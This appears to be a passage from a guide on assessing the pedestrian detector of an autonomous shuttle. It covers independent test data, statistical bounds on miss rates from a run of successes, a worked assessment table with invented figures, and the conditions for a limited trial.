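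In his example, Hawkins avoids the problem by using one dataset to choose among many candidate models and another to check the chosen model. People who took no part in development make the second dataset and add images of difficult conditions, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. These images are good for finding weaknesses, but a test full of rare conditions exaggerates the average failure rate unless the tester weights the results by how often each condition occurs.

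Even a separate team should not test with downloaded public images, because a detector from a public website may have been trained on the same images, and its publisher may not say so. The shuttle's testers should film new encounters on the route and withhold the recordings from the developers until the test is over.

Results of complete assessments are seldom published, and Smith and colleagues describe their method without reporting its results on a real system. The insurance institute's night-time braking tests are a partial exception, since they covered whole cars, but the researchers could not examine the cars' internal workings. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test, of a general-purpose image model on 289 pictures of military vehicles cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. The model classified 81% of the pictures correctly in one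 video, 88% in another and 45% in the third. The paper attributes the variation to video quality. The study looked at ways to find systematic errors and did not assess a system for use, but the result shows why testers should report each condition separately.

### What a run of successes proves

Suppose the detector finds every pedestrian in *n* independent encounters. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is

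(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*)

The chance of seeing no misses in *n* encounters falls to 5% when the miss rate *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no misses can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 encounters without a miss, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. If the shuttle meets 200 pedestrians a day, the test has not ruled out a miss every five days.

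One miss raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need roughly 4,700 encounters to support the same claim. If developers fix the fault, they cannot delete the miss and still count the 2,999 successes, because those were recorded with the old version.

The limit applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 60 of the 3,000 encounters took place in rain, the limit for rain is 3/60, or 5%. The encounters also have to be independent, so 3,000 with the same few commuters provide much weaker evidence than 3,000 with different people.

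### A worked assessment of the shuttle

Suppose the operator wants to run the shuttle without an attendant at up to 25 mph, all year. The operator downloaded a detector and adapted it with 20,000 street images from a supplier. The detector's publisher says it trained the model on COCO and some other street images, but refuses to release those images or a training record. The shuttle brakes if either its camera or its lidar detects someone. The figures below are invented.

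| Claim | Evidence | Result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector is the file its publisher released | Valid signature and matching hashes | Supported | The model may have been faulty when the publisher signed it |
| The downloaded model has a known and acceptable history | No training record; a backdoor scan found nothing | Not supported; high risk | Hidden triggers, unknown gaps in the training data |
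| The street images resemble the route | A classifier told them apart with 60% accuracy on 1,000 images | Rejected: 5% of the street images show dusk, against 30% from the route | Neither collection includes snow |
| The labels suit the braking task | Independent annotators relabelled 300 images | Rejected: nine people on scooters had no box. The operator corrected all the labels and retrained | Labels in the publisher's data |
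| The sensors detect pedestrians in dry daylight | 3,000 new encounters: the camera missed 30 people, the lidar missed 24, and no person escaped both | Joint miss rate below about 1 in 1,000 | Rare shared causes of failure |
| The sensors detect pedestrians at dusk | 150 new encounters, with no joint misses | Joint miss rate below about 1 in 50 | Far too few encounters |
| The shuttle stops for a person it has detected | 60 track runs with a dummy, all successful | Failure rate below about 5% | Wet roads and worn brakes |
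| The shuttle stops safely if the camera fails | 60 runs with a blank picture and 60 with a frozen one | Blank picture passed. Frozen picture failed 12 times, then passed 60 new runs after a repair | Failure rate could still be near 5%; thin dirt and fog untested |

The detection tests used the retrained detector because the operator no longer planned to use the old one.

In daylight, the camera and lidar never missed the same person in 3,000 encounters. That result is consistent with independent failures, which would produce about 0.24 joint misses on average, but also with a shared cause that disables both sensors once in several thousand encounters. The tester can therefore report the upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for joint misses, but cannot multiply the two sensors' miss rates to claim 1 in 12,500.

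The frozen picture is the most useful finding because the operator could repair the fault. The shuttle's monitor had checked only the timestamps, so the engineers added a comparison of successive frames. The 60 new runs show that the repair usually works, but they are too few to support driving without an attendant.

### What the tester can conclude without the training data

By Sandia's standard, the tester cannot satisfactorily assess the model's performance because the training data are missing. The 3,000 road encounters are still evidence of how the detector would perform in similar encounters, whatever data the model was trained on, provided that the test images were new to it.

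The tester can't rule out a backdoor, or predict how the detector will treat people who were rare in both the hidden data and the test, such as wheelchair users. Nobody can tell without the images whether the publisher included any wheelchair users. The tester also can't conclude from the secrecy that the model is unsafe, because the publisher may have a legitimate reason for it, such as a contract or the privacy of the people in the pictures.

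To let the tester learn more without taking the data away, the publisher could run the tester's program on its own computers and return only counts, such as the share of images taken at dusk or the number that match the test set. The tester would have to trust the publisher to run the program honestly, or watch it run. For future purchases, the Department of Defense suggests asking for bids with different levels of disclosure. The operator could then compare the price of access with the cost of the extra testing it would need without access.

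When a tester cannot run the model separately from the vehicle, the guidebook recommends testing for known weaknesses of machine learning, including large reactions to small changes in the input and very poor performance in the worst conditions. For the shuttle, this could mean repeating a successful track run with the dummy turned slightly or wearing a different coat.

### The decision

On this evidence, the tester should refuse the operator's request. The results for dusk are too weak, there are none for snow, and nobody can account for the downloaded model. The tester could still approve a limited trial under these conditions:

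- The shuttle runs only in dry daylight, at no more than 12 mph, with an attendant at the controls.
- A separate, conventional program brakes for any solid object that the lidar measures in the shuttle's path. It does not use the downloaded model, so a hidden trigger in that model could not disable it.
- The shuttle stops if either sensor fails its checks, and runs only the version of the software that the tester examined.

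The lower speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter. The attendant offers less protection than it may seem. According to the guidebook, human monitoring has to remain effective when people are tired or bored, and an attendant who has watched the shuttle brake correctly for weeks may react slowly when it fails to. The tester should measure the attendant's reactions during the trial.

The operator would repeat the image comparison every week. At the usual 5% significance level, it should expect two or three false alarms a year, so it should check labelled images after an alarm before suspending the service. People would also label a random sample of footage, including scenes where both sensors reported an empty road. If both sensors had missed a pedestrian, the trial would stop until the engineers found the cause.

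The same trial can supply some of the missing evidence. If a driver takes the shuttle along the route at dusk with the automatic braking switched off, the sensors can record encounters without anyone's safety depending on the detector. At 40 encounters an evening, collecting 3,000 would take 75 evenings. If every person was detected by at least one sensor, the tester could consider extending the service to dusk, still with an attendant.

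Kapusta and colleagues would require a new assessment after any major change, which here would include a new detector, an update to the lidar's software or a different route. The operator could address the model's unknown history by replacing the downloaded detector with one that has a full training record, but it would then have to repeat the 3,000 daylight encounters, because the old results came from a different model.
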